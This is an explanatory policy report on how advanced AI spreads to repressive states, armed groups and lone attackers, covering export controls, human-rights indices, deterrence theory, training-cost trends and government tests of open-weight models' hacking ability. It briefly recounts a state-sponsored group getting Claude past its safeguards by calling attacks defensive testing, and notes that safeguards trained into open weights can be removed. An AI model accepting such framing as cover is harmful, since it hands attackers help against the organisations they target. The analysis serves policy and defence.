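# The spread of advanced AI to repressive states and terrorist groups

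## The actors, the technology and the points of control

General-purpose AI systems write software, translate, search large bodies of text and explain science for anyone with access, including repressive governments and terrorist groups. A system that sorts patient records for a hospital can also sort intercepted messages for a secret police force. Specialists use the term proliferation, familiar from nuclear policy, for the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. Some of the remedies also resemble nuclear ones, such as export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods or technology go abroad. How well a remedy works depends on who wants the technology and which part of it they still lack.

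### The technology

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The model behind the most expensive tier of a chatbot subscription is usually one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. An employer could give it the company accounts one day and a contract dispute the next, and get professional work both times. Definitions differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, sets the threshold at all or almost all cognitive tasks and describes AGI as hypothetical.

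In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and that AI agents could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. The same systems still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture. Developers have since released stronger models, so the half-hour figure is out of date as of autumn 2026, but nobody has established that any of these models is AGI. A system can be misused without being AGI, because one that finds flaws in software is useful to a hacker even if it can't count objects reliably.

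Compute is the processing power that trains and runs models. Training a frontier model uses whole data centres for months. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, 10,000 times as many as the earlier GPT-2 (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030, but that it would take tens of millions of chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people uses, and hundreds of billions of dollars.

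Training an AI model produces a file containing its weights, the numbers the model has learned. This file can be copied like any other, and anyone who has it and enough chips can run the model. Running the model takes far less compute than training it, though an interior ministry would need many more chips than one person would.

A closed model's weights stay with the developer or a licensed host. People use the model through an account, as with an ordinary browser chatbot, so the company can monitor their use and close the account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. Anyone can then run a small one on a laptop without an internet connection, and the developer cannot recall it. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

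Safeguards are the training, filters and account monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. A chatbot will usually refuse to write a program that steals passwords, and a user who keeps rephrasing the request may lose their account. Developers combine these measures because each sometimes fails. A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards trained into its weights, and a user with some skill can remove those with further training. This is one reason misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, a point from the 2026 survey that IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights.

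Arguments about danger most often depend on the last term, uplift, which is what an actor can do with AI beyond what they could do with other available means, such as web search. A home baker gains nothing from a chatbot that repeats a recipe already on the kitchen shelf, but does gain if the chatbot helps work out why the loaves always collapse. Researchers measure uplift by comparing a group that does a task with AI to a group that does the same task with, say, the internet but no AI. The result depends on the people in the study as much as on the model. A novice may gain a lot from an explanation that a trained chemist does not need, while a large security service may gain most from having AI do thousands of hours of tedious reading overnight.

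### Four kinds of actor

China builds its own frontier models. Chan writes in *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the world's top models and that the most powerful computing clusters are in those two countries. The Chinese state has a very large budget, rich technology companies and its own researchers. It can also keep its use of AI more secret than any other actor discussed here, because it can run a model on its own machines in its own territory, where no foreign company can see what the model is used for. It is mainly short of the best chips.

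The Gulf monarchies, Russia and Iran mostly buy or rent advanced AI. Emirati and Russian developers train some models of their own, but the strongest systems come from other countries. The Gulf monarchies have money, can hire foreign engineers and can sign contracts openly, so their suppliers learn a fair amount about what they are acquiring. Russia and Iran have engineers and experienced intelligence services, but sanctions cut them off from many ordinary sellers. They therefore have more reason to use front companies and diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes controlled goods to a forbidden one.

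Organised armed groups live on "taxes", extortion, smuggling and donations. Some have thousands of members, but few of those members have technical training, and all of the groups have to hide from police or an air force. They could not hide a data centre or pay for one. Belfield puts frontier training out of reach even of academic groups and start-ups. Armed groups therefore use models built by others, which is less of a handicap than it was. Brookings' *Democratizing harm*, a report on an earlier generation of the technology, observed that AI-equipped drones, cyberattacks and online influence campaigns had until shortly before required the resources of a wealthy state, and that cheap off-the-shelf AI had changed this. Chan puts the price of access to a frontier model at several hundred dollars.

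A lone attacker relies on personal savings and has no staff. Working alone makes the plan easier to keep secret, because there are no accomplices to inform on it, but the attacker must supply every skill it requires. AI might provide some of the skills an accomplice would have brought, so the question of uplift, or how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities, matters more for lone attackers than for any other actor.

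Models, data, cloud services and skilled people all move between state and non-state actors, as Qi Haotian points out in a reply to Chan in the same collection. A government can also give an allied militia technology that it first obtained for itself.

### What a human-rights score measures

Whether a state has "weak human-rights norms" is partly a matter of opinion, but researchers have spent decades trying to measure it. They count different things, and those differences matter when someone proposes using the measures to decide who gets a technology.

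Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives 195 countries and 13 territories a score out of 100. Analysts for Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, answer 25 questions about each place and award up to 4 points per question. Ten questions concern political rights, such as whether elections are fair and whether an opposition could win one. The other 15 concern civil liberties, which cover expression and belief, association, the rule of law and personal autonomy. For 2025 the United States scored 81, Russia 12, Iran 10 and China 9. Freedom House (2026) admits in its methodology that some subjectivity is unavoidable. The 2026 edition involved 134 analysts and 28 advisers, and analysts have to defend their proposed scores at regional meetings.

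The score measures how free people are, regardless of who restricts their freedom, so a very low score does not always reflect the government's actions alone. Sudan's score fell to 1 point after the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force, carried out mass killings while seizing the city of El Fasher.

V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, is better known for classifying regimes. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use four classes:

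- A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive.
- An electoral autocracy has them, but without enough free speech, free association or fairness for them to count as democratic.
- An electoral democracy meets that standard.
- A liberal democracy adds courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and equality before the law.

At the end of 2025, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar were closed autocracies. Russia and Iran were electoral autocracies, though Iran was a borderline case that might belong in the closed category. The United States was an electoral democracy, having just lost its status as a liberal democracy.

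Regime type describes how rulers gain and hold office, while physical-integrity scores measure how they treat people physically. One long-running example, the Political Terror Scale, covers state-sanctioned killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The QoG Institute, a Gothenburg research centre that republishes the data, notes that the scale does not measure terrorism. Coders read the annual country reports of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department and assign a level from 1 to 5. The QoG Institute's *Political Terror Scale* page reproduces the definitions of these levels. At level 1, nobody is imprisoned for their views and torture is rare. At level 3, political imprisonment is extensive, and executions or other political murders may be common. At level 5, the terror extends to the whole population.

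Regime type, record of abuse and rivalry with the United States are separate criteria, though policy debates often conflate them. At the end of 2025 Hungary was an electoral autocracy, like Russia, but it was also an American ally in NATO with a Freedom House score of 65. Ukraine was also an electoral autocracy. The three Gulf monarchies in the same class as China are long-standing security partners of Washington, while China is its chief rival. Abuse also varies within a class. In Tanzania, another electoral autocracy, Freedom House reports at least 1,000 deaths in violence against protesters around the 2025 election. A rule aimed at rivals and a rule aimed at abusers would therefore bar different sets of customers.

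A further difficulty for AI is that these measures cover only what happens inside a country. Freedom House analysts score domestic conditions and events, and the Political Terror Scale's *PTS Codebook* limits political terror to what agents of the state do within its territory. Russia's Freedom House score stayed at 12 through a fourth year of full-scale war in Ukraine, and it does not count the Ukrainians whom Russian forces kill. These numbers are therefore little help in assessing the danger of AI in weapons. The Political Terror Scale may also understate repression by a government that watches its citizens so closely that protest never starts, since such a government has less need to torture or kill. Freedom House's questions about expression and association would still capture the loss of freedom. None of the indices scores armed groups separately, so outsiders have to judge them by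 what they announce and what they do.

### Where access can be limited

Anyone who wants to use a capable model needs chips, owned or rented, and either a copy of the weights or an account with a company that holds them. The supplier of each can refuse to provide it.

Chips are the easiest point of control to monitor. Belfield bases this claim on their physical nature, since frontier data centres are huge, expensive and visible, and only one to three companies do the work at many steps of the supply chain. By contrast, each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The argument assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or a way of spreading training across many sites, would undercut it.

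Model weights are much harder to guard than a building full of hardware. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for them. The third should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, but stopping a state takes the fourth or fifth. In September 2024, Belfield judged that no company had reached the third.

The table gives a rough estimate of how far each point of control reaches each kind of actor.

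| Point of control | China | Gulf monarchies, Russia, Iran | Armed groups | Lone attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (licensing sales) | Strong, less smuggling and home-made chips | Strong for large data centres | Almost none | None |
| Rented compute (checking who rents) | Good where the host cooperates | Good where the host cooperates | Weak: small rentals look alike | Weak |
| Closed weights (preventing theft) | Vital: a very capable thief | Vital against Russia and Iran | Matters if someone passes on a stolen copy | Matters if a stolen copy leaks |
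| Accounts (refusing or closing them) | Partial: false accounts, own models | Partial: front companies | The main lever | The main lever |
| Published models (deciding whether to publish) | Before release only | Before release only | Before release only | Before release only |

Hardware controls can constrain governments but have little effect on a person with a laptop. Almost the only way to restrict small actors is to close their accounts with AI companies. This stops working once a developer has published the weights of a model good enough for the attacker's task, because the attacker can then use it without an account. A government still needs a great many chips to run a published model for an entire police service, and it has to buy or rent them from someone.

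## Why it matters who has the technology

A government that refuses a chip licence, or a company that closes an account, assumes that the same model is more dangerous with some users than with others. The argument behind that assumption is short:

1. AI raises the harm an actor can do.
2. Some actors hold back less than others, because they care less about the lives at stake, answer to no voters or do not fear retaliation.
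3. The more widely AI spreads, the more of these actors have it.
4. Wider access therefore raises expected harm, which is the harm an attack would do multiplied by its probability.

The steps in this argument do not hold equally well for an interior ministry and a lone attacker, and the conclusion does not account for any benefits of the same access.

### Ability and motive

Mass killing takes both the wish to do it and the skill. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague, he writes, probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. He lists exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. The biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have carried out the anthrax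 attacks of 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent because, Amodei says, even they could not make or obtain one.

AI could give people who have only the motive the skill they lack. Amodei compares this to technical support, in which a model would guide an average person through a complicated process over weeks or months and help fix whatever went wrong. He reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This is a company's estimate about its own products, and it covers parts of the work rather than the production of a finished weapon.

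More capability does not always lead to more harm. In the reply to Chan, Qi argues that AI tools for biological design are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily. A deepfake likewise does limited damage alone and much more as part of a coordinated campaign in a fragile country. The claim that AI increases the harm an actor can do is therefore strongest for actors who already have access to the other things they need to cause it.

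AI can also remove a restraint on governments. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and Amodei points out that there are often limits to how inhumane people will be. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd from their own city. A ruler with autonomous drones and automated surveillance would need the consent of far fewer people. An actor's restraint therefore depends partly on its character and partly on how many others have to go along.

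### The few who would do it

For lone attackers and small groups, the best-known version of the argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (less so). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

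Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". Police cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group, and states have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security is at stake. People also want very different things, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

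Bostrom illustrates the danger with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his version, a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery are enough, and he thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, out of ideological hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. A weapon that is harder to make can be as dangerous if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen able to kill billions, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

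Punishment does not solve this problem, because some of these people would act even if they were certain to get caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. His evidence is that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. This shows that such people exist but gives little indication of how many there are. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

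### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers helps show what wider access changes. Suppose that 20 groups might attempt a serious attack. Each has a 1% chance of trying in any year, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success, so each group has a 0.1% chance of a successful attack that year (0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001). The chance that none of the 20 succeeds is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so the chance of at least one success is about 2%.

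If each of *n* groups has a chance *a* of making an attempt in a given year, and each attempt has a chance *s* of success, the chance of at least one success that year is 1 − (1 − *a* × *s*)ⁿ.

| Invented case | Groups | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | At least one success in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 1% | 10% | 2.0% | 18% |
| AI raises the success rate | 20 | 1% | 50% | 9.5% | 63% |
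| Fewer groups, original odds | 5 | 1% | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Fewer groups, AI raises the success rate | 5 | 1% | 50% | 2.5% | 22% |

In the last case, keeping the technology from 15 of the 20 groups almost cancels a fivefold improvement in the attackers' success rate. A threefold improvement, the top of Amodei's range, would raise the original 2% to about 5.8%.

The formula assumes that one group's attempt or success has no bearing on another's, but real groups follow the same news and may use the same model. In the extreme case, each group still has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, but they all try in the same year. No group tries in 99 years out of 100. In the other year all 20 try, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. The risk of a successful attack in any given year then falls from 2% to 0.9%, but the long-run average number of successful attacks stays the same, because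 the bad year brings two on average, and emergency services would have to cope with both at once.

Imitation is worse because it leads to more attempts. Bostrom expects that one such attack would give people everywhere the idea, which would raise the 1% figure for the other groups. A police crackdown after the attack could lower it again.

The table can also overstate how much removing groups reduces the risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, halving changes the outcome in only about 5 to 10% of the possibilities. Halving also helps little when there are very many would-be attackers.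 At the table's original odds, 8,000 of them produce a yearly risk of 99.97%, and 4,000 still produce a risk of 98%.

Restricting access to a dangerous technology does the most good while few people are capable of using it in an attack. Bostrom argues that if, for several years, only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could use a new biological technique, closer screening of job applicants would meaningfully reduce the danger. An AI system that could replace these specialists would shorten that period.

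### States and the fear of retaliation

Political scientists had a version of this argument about nuclear weapons decades ago. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) rejected the common fear that only a limited number of states have a good enough character to hold the bomb, so that each new owner makes war more likely. He argued that rulers want a country they can go on ruling, and nuclear retaliation could destroy it.

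Waltz's examples are two rulers whom many Westerners considered irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda quickly stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya limited his 1977 clashes with Egypt and accepted mediation. Waltz claimed only that such men consider what they could lose, not that they make intricate calculations. He also expected governments with radical domestic policies to become cautious abroad, because a weak state that threatens a nuclear power's vital interests risks destruction.

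Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Waltz about who makes the decisions. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book in which the two debate the question, Sagan argues that military organisations follow inflexible routines and protect their own interests. Stable deterrence requires that no state attacks a rival that is still building its arsenal, that each side's weapons can survive a surprise attack, and that no weapon goes off by accident or without authority. Sagan doubts that armies without firm civilian control will meet these conditions. He also argues that officers look more favourably than civilians on preventive war, partly because they are trained to define victory as the enemy's military defeat. He compares the superpowers' survival of the cold war to a walk across thin ice, which does not prove that others can cross safely.

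*Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. The ten-year column in the table similarly shows how a small yearly risk adds up.

Only part of Waltz's reassurance applies to AI. Deterrence requires that the victim can tell who attacked and that the attacker has something to lose. Waltz thought that no state could count on firing a nuclear weapon anonymously, but Qi lists the difficulty of identifying the attacker, especially in cyberattacks, among the main dangers of AI in the hands of non-state groups. An armed group that governs a town has something its enemies can threaten to take, while a lone attacker who expects to die has almost nothing.

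Amodei doubts that even nuclear deterrence between states would survive much more powerful AI. Such AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. A state might also subdue another through surveillance and propaganda, without there being a clear moment for a nuclear response. He concedes that these things may be impossible, and he does not show that they are likely.

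In Waltz's own example, Amin was careful with Britain while he slaughtered members of tribes he disliked inside Uganda. Fear of retaliation protected foreigners but not his own citizens. Amodei similarly concludes that even if several powers held each other in check, each could still use AI to repress its own population. The danger that repressive governments will use AI against their own people is therefore a stronger reason to keep it from them than the danger that they will attack their neighbours.

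### Attention, territory and mass death

Many terrorists may not want mass killing. In the 1970s Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at RAND, argued that terrorists wanted a large audience more than a large number of deaths. A massacre can lose a group its supporters and foreign sponsors, and a group that wants territory needs living people to govern and tax. Jenkins revised this view after later attacks, especially those of 11 September 2001, and wrote that many terrorists now wanted both. His earlier view still fits some groups, so a group's goals are a better guide to the risk that it will attempt mass killing than the label "terrorist" is.

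The objection lowers the number of groups in the invented example. If only 4 of the 20 groups want mass death, the yearly risk at the original odds is 0.4%. If AI then raises those groups' success rate to 50%, the risk is back at 2%.

A group can also use AI for small attacks. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, agrees that many groups calibrate their violence carefully. He counts new biological weapons among the greater risks from AI, but thinks terrorists' use of AI for targeted killing at a distance gets too little attention. He names three things that discourage anyone from using autonomous weapons: they may hit the wrong target, an expensive system may fail, and killing the wrong people has political and moral consequences. He expects all three to restrain states more than terrorists, who often attack undefended places with cheap weapons and tolerate poor aim.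 This is a more concrete reason to expect less restraint from some actors than a general claim about how they value life would be. Fishman co-founded Cinder, which sells safety services to AI companies, and he discloses this interest.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears about biological weapons is that attackers may lack a motive to use them. A pathogen may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not fit the military fantasies of many violent men. Most disturbed individuals would also fail to complete the months of careful work required. He answers that motives change, that ideological attackers such as the 11 September hijackers did prepare for a long time, and that the wish to kill as many people as possible has to arise only once. He still doubts that an attack would come as soon as many people could carry one out. His argument that one attacker is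 enough is persuasive for a contagious disease, which spreads without further help from the attacker. It is weaker for drones, because the total harm depends on how many people use them and how often.

### Democracies at war

Elected governments have killed civilians on an enormous scale. Bostrom recalls that many scientists justified working on the atomic bomb by arguing that Nazi Germany might build one first. They kept working after Germany's defeat, and the United States used the bomb on Japanese cities as soon as it was ready.

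In a 2006 study, the political scientist Alexander Downes found two main reasons why states target civilians in war. One is desperation in a long war of attrition, when leaders want to win and to save their own soldiers' lives. The other is a plan to seize and keep land where an enemy population lives. Democracy did not prevent these attacks, and in a war of attrition, pressure from voters to limit casualties can make attacking foreign civilians more tempting.

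This weakens the claim that answering to voters makes a government safer, at least for people who cannot vote in its elections. Democracies still have courts, opposition parties and a free press, which protect citizens from their own government better than autocracies do. But a democracy fighting a long war with heavy losses may be a greater danger to foreign civilians than an autocracy at peace.

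Bostrom describes a related danger that could arise even between governments that are not unusually cruel. If a new technology gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, they would have reason to attack out of fear of each other. Their attitudes would still matter, and he notes that the same weapons would be far less alarming between countries that get along as well as Finland and Sweden.

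### Power in a few hands

Denying AI to some actors leaves it with others, who may abuse it themselves. Amodei ranks those he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power: the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with leading AI industries second, non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. His main fear about AI weapons is that they could leave too few "fingers on the button". Because such weapons and AI surveillance need few operators, they could let a small group get around the safeguards that normally stop a democratic army from turning on its own population.

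Amodei still wants democracies to have powerful AI for defence, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have it. He would ban its use for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda and put autonomous weapons under close oversight. The Decoder, a technology news site, questions how well this works in practice. Claude already runs in classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. The site accepts that this does not fundamentally contradict Amodei's limits, but warns that his company's products could strengthen autocracy at home. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in democratic governments being well supplied with AI.

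Surveillance that protects people from attacks by small groups can also empower repressive states. To stop such groups, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers can intervene at once. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP. A government could use this system to stop someone from making a bomb, but it could also use it to stop every opposition meeting. Bostrom says almost nothing about such drawbacks, but explains that he does not mean to imply they are weak.

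Wider access also helps people defend themselves. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could counter AI-driven drones, hacking and propaganda, which is a reason to want more than one party to have it. He thinks defenders may keep up with attackers in cyberspace if they invest enough, but he is less hopeful about biology, where a disease spreads by itself while testing, vaccination and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people quickly. Opening the most capable biological tools to everyone would therefore probably help attackers more than defenders. Withholding tools that find software flaws, however, could help attackers if it left hospitals and small firms unable to find the flaws that hackers already knew about.

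## How AI capability spreads, and how fast

An interior ministry and a three-person terrorist cell can use the same model, but they will probably get it in different ways. The table lists seven routes to advanced AI, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Route | What the actor needs | Who can see it happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | A means of payment and an internet connection | The AI company | Refusals, monitoring, closing the account |
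| Downloading weights | Storage, chips and someone who can set the model up | The download site, but nobody need see the use | A decision not to publish |
| Renting compute | Money by the hour, and a model to run | The cloud company | Identity checks, rules on foreign customers |
| Buying a finished system | A contract and staff to operate it | The seller, the banks, perhaps the seller's government | Refusal to sell, export licences, sanctions |
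| Copying a model through its outputs | A great many answers from a stronger model, plus chips and engineers | The company that runs the stronger model | Limits on accounts, hiding the model's reasoning |
| Stealing weights | Skilled hackers or an insider, then chips | The victim, if its staff notice | Security at the developer |
| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands of chips, a large power supply, expert staff | Chip sellers, power companies, satellite analysts | Chip controls |

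The easiest way to acquire AI depends on the actor. A ministry with a large budget and no engineers will find it easier to buy a surveillance system than to set up a downloaded model.

### From an account to a training run

Anyone with an account can use some of the strongest models for a monthly fee, and even a state with its own models may accept the monitoring that comes with an account. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive security testing, then used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations.

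Users who download a model's weights avoid this monitoring. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the size of the best open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. It also says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

Most people don't own enough AI chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, so holding the model in memory would take eight chips with 192 gigabytes apiece. The analyst firm RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Moonshot attached a custom licence to the weights, TechInformed reports, but a licence does little to stop someone already planning a crime.

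Someone who lacks the chips to run a downloaded model can rent them from a cloud company. The company knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but not necessarily which model they run or why.

The seller of a finished system does the technical work for the buyer. A police force might get cameras, face-recognition software, servers and officer training in one contract. The force may also need the seller for repairs and updates, which leaves the seller some influence after delivery.

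In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The developer needs a reasonably good model to start from, so distillation suits companies and states rather than terrorist cells. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) describes a widespread belief that distillation explains much of Chinese developers' progress, though several of them deny it.

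A thief who steals a model's weights gets the model itself rather than an imitation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Terrorist groups seem the least likely of these. Recovering a stolen file would not guarantee that the thief no longer had the model, because Barnett notes that nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

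Training a frontier model is the hardest route to advanced AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems, and report that the cost of these systems grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Chips alone would not be enough, because a very large training run is also difficult to engineer.

Specialised models can take much less computation to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. Controls that apply only to the largest training runs would not cover these tools.

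*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades how ready various countermeasures are. Limiting access to approved users, or limiting which models developers publish, requires no new technology, but these measures work only before a model's weights are stolen or published. Protecting weights from theft still needs significant work. Models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes, might limit the damage after weights are stolen or published, but they lack even working prototypes.

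### Two effects of cheaper training

Even the hardest route gets easier over time, because the same money buys a better model. Pilz and colleagues divide this into two steps. Money buys computation at a rate that depends on the hardware, and computation buys performance at a rate that depends on the training methods. In their notation, an investment of *i* dollars produces performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

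Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed for one standard image-recognition task halved every nine months because methods improved.

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, for the richest developer as well as the poorest. A large company therefore reaches a new ability first, a smaller company reaches it later, and by the time an individual can afford it, the large company has more advanced abilities.

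Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today and a smaller actor can spend $1 million. The cost would have to fall by a factor of 1,000 before that actor could train the same model. That would take about 6.3 years if the cost fell threefold every year (log 1,000 ÷ log 3), or about 3.9 years if it fell sixfold every year.

The past cases Pilz and colleagues give are closer to the slower rate. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a little under fourfold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 price, or about threefold a year. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed falls by anywhere from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times, the wait would be only about 20 months, and a government that planned for six years could be badly wrong.

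At the same time, the performance effect lets the leader build a more capable model on the same budget. After 6.3 years at the threefold rate, $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. Leaders also increase their budgets and keep their best methods secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023.

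Dangerous abilities will therefore probably appear first at a few large developers, which gives them and their governments some time to respond. A company with the newest model can look for flaws in its own software before a hacker with an older model finds them. For other uses, the leading developers' advantage protects nobody. Pilz and colleagues point out that face recognition has already reached error rates as low as one in 1,000 on one test. A police force that wants to identify people at a protest would gain little from a better system, and a better system in someone else's hands would not protect the protesters.

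### Why published weights shorten the wait

The calculation above assumes that every actor has to train its own model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other actors pay only to run it, which can cost very little.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the cost of one long run of a simulated attack on a company network. It was about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, so the real cost of the computing may differ, and DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack as the others. The figures are still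 many thousands of times smaller than the cost of training the models.

An actor with $1 million therefore has to wait only until someone publishes a model as good as the one it wants, rather than four or six years for training to become cheap.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI had earlier put the figure at three months.

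AISI looked only at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones for experts, and also had them attack simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have caught up somewhat. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large improvements in two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

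AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, and that it was still well below the strongest closed American models.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot had put it online but before its target date for publishing the weights. In their assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

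A second test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The worst outcome is that an attacker can run any code they like. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

These results are preliminary, and the network was easier to attack than a real one. The testers gave the model its initial access, nobody defended the network, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a path to the goal. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but these are much easier targets than a well-run bank. With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. Kimi K3's overall score for hacking ability also has a wide margin of error, because it comes only from the browser test.

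For a criminal, the gap between Kimi K3 and the closed American models is probably smaller than the step counts suggest. The testers switched off the safeguards around the closed models to find out the most those models could do, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

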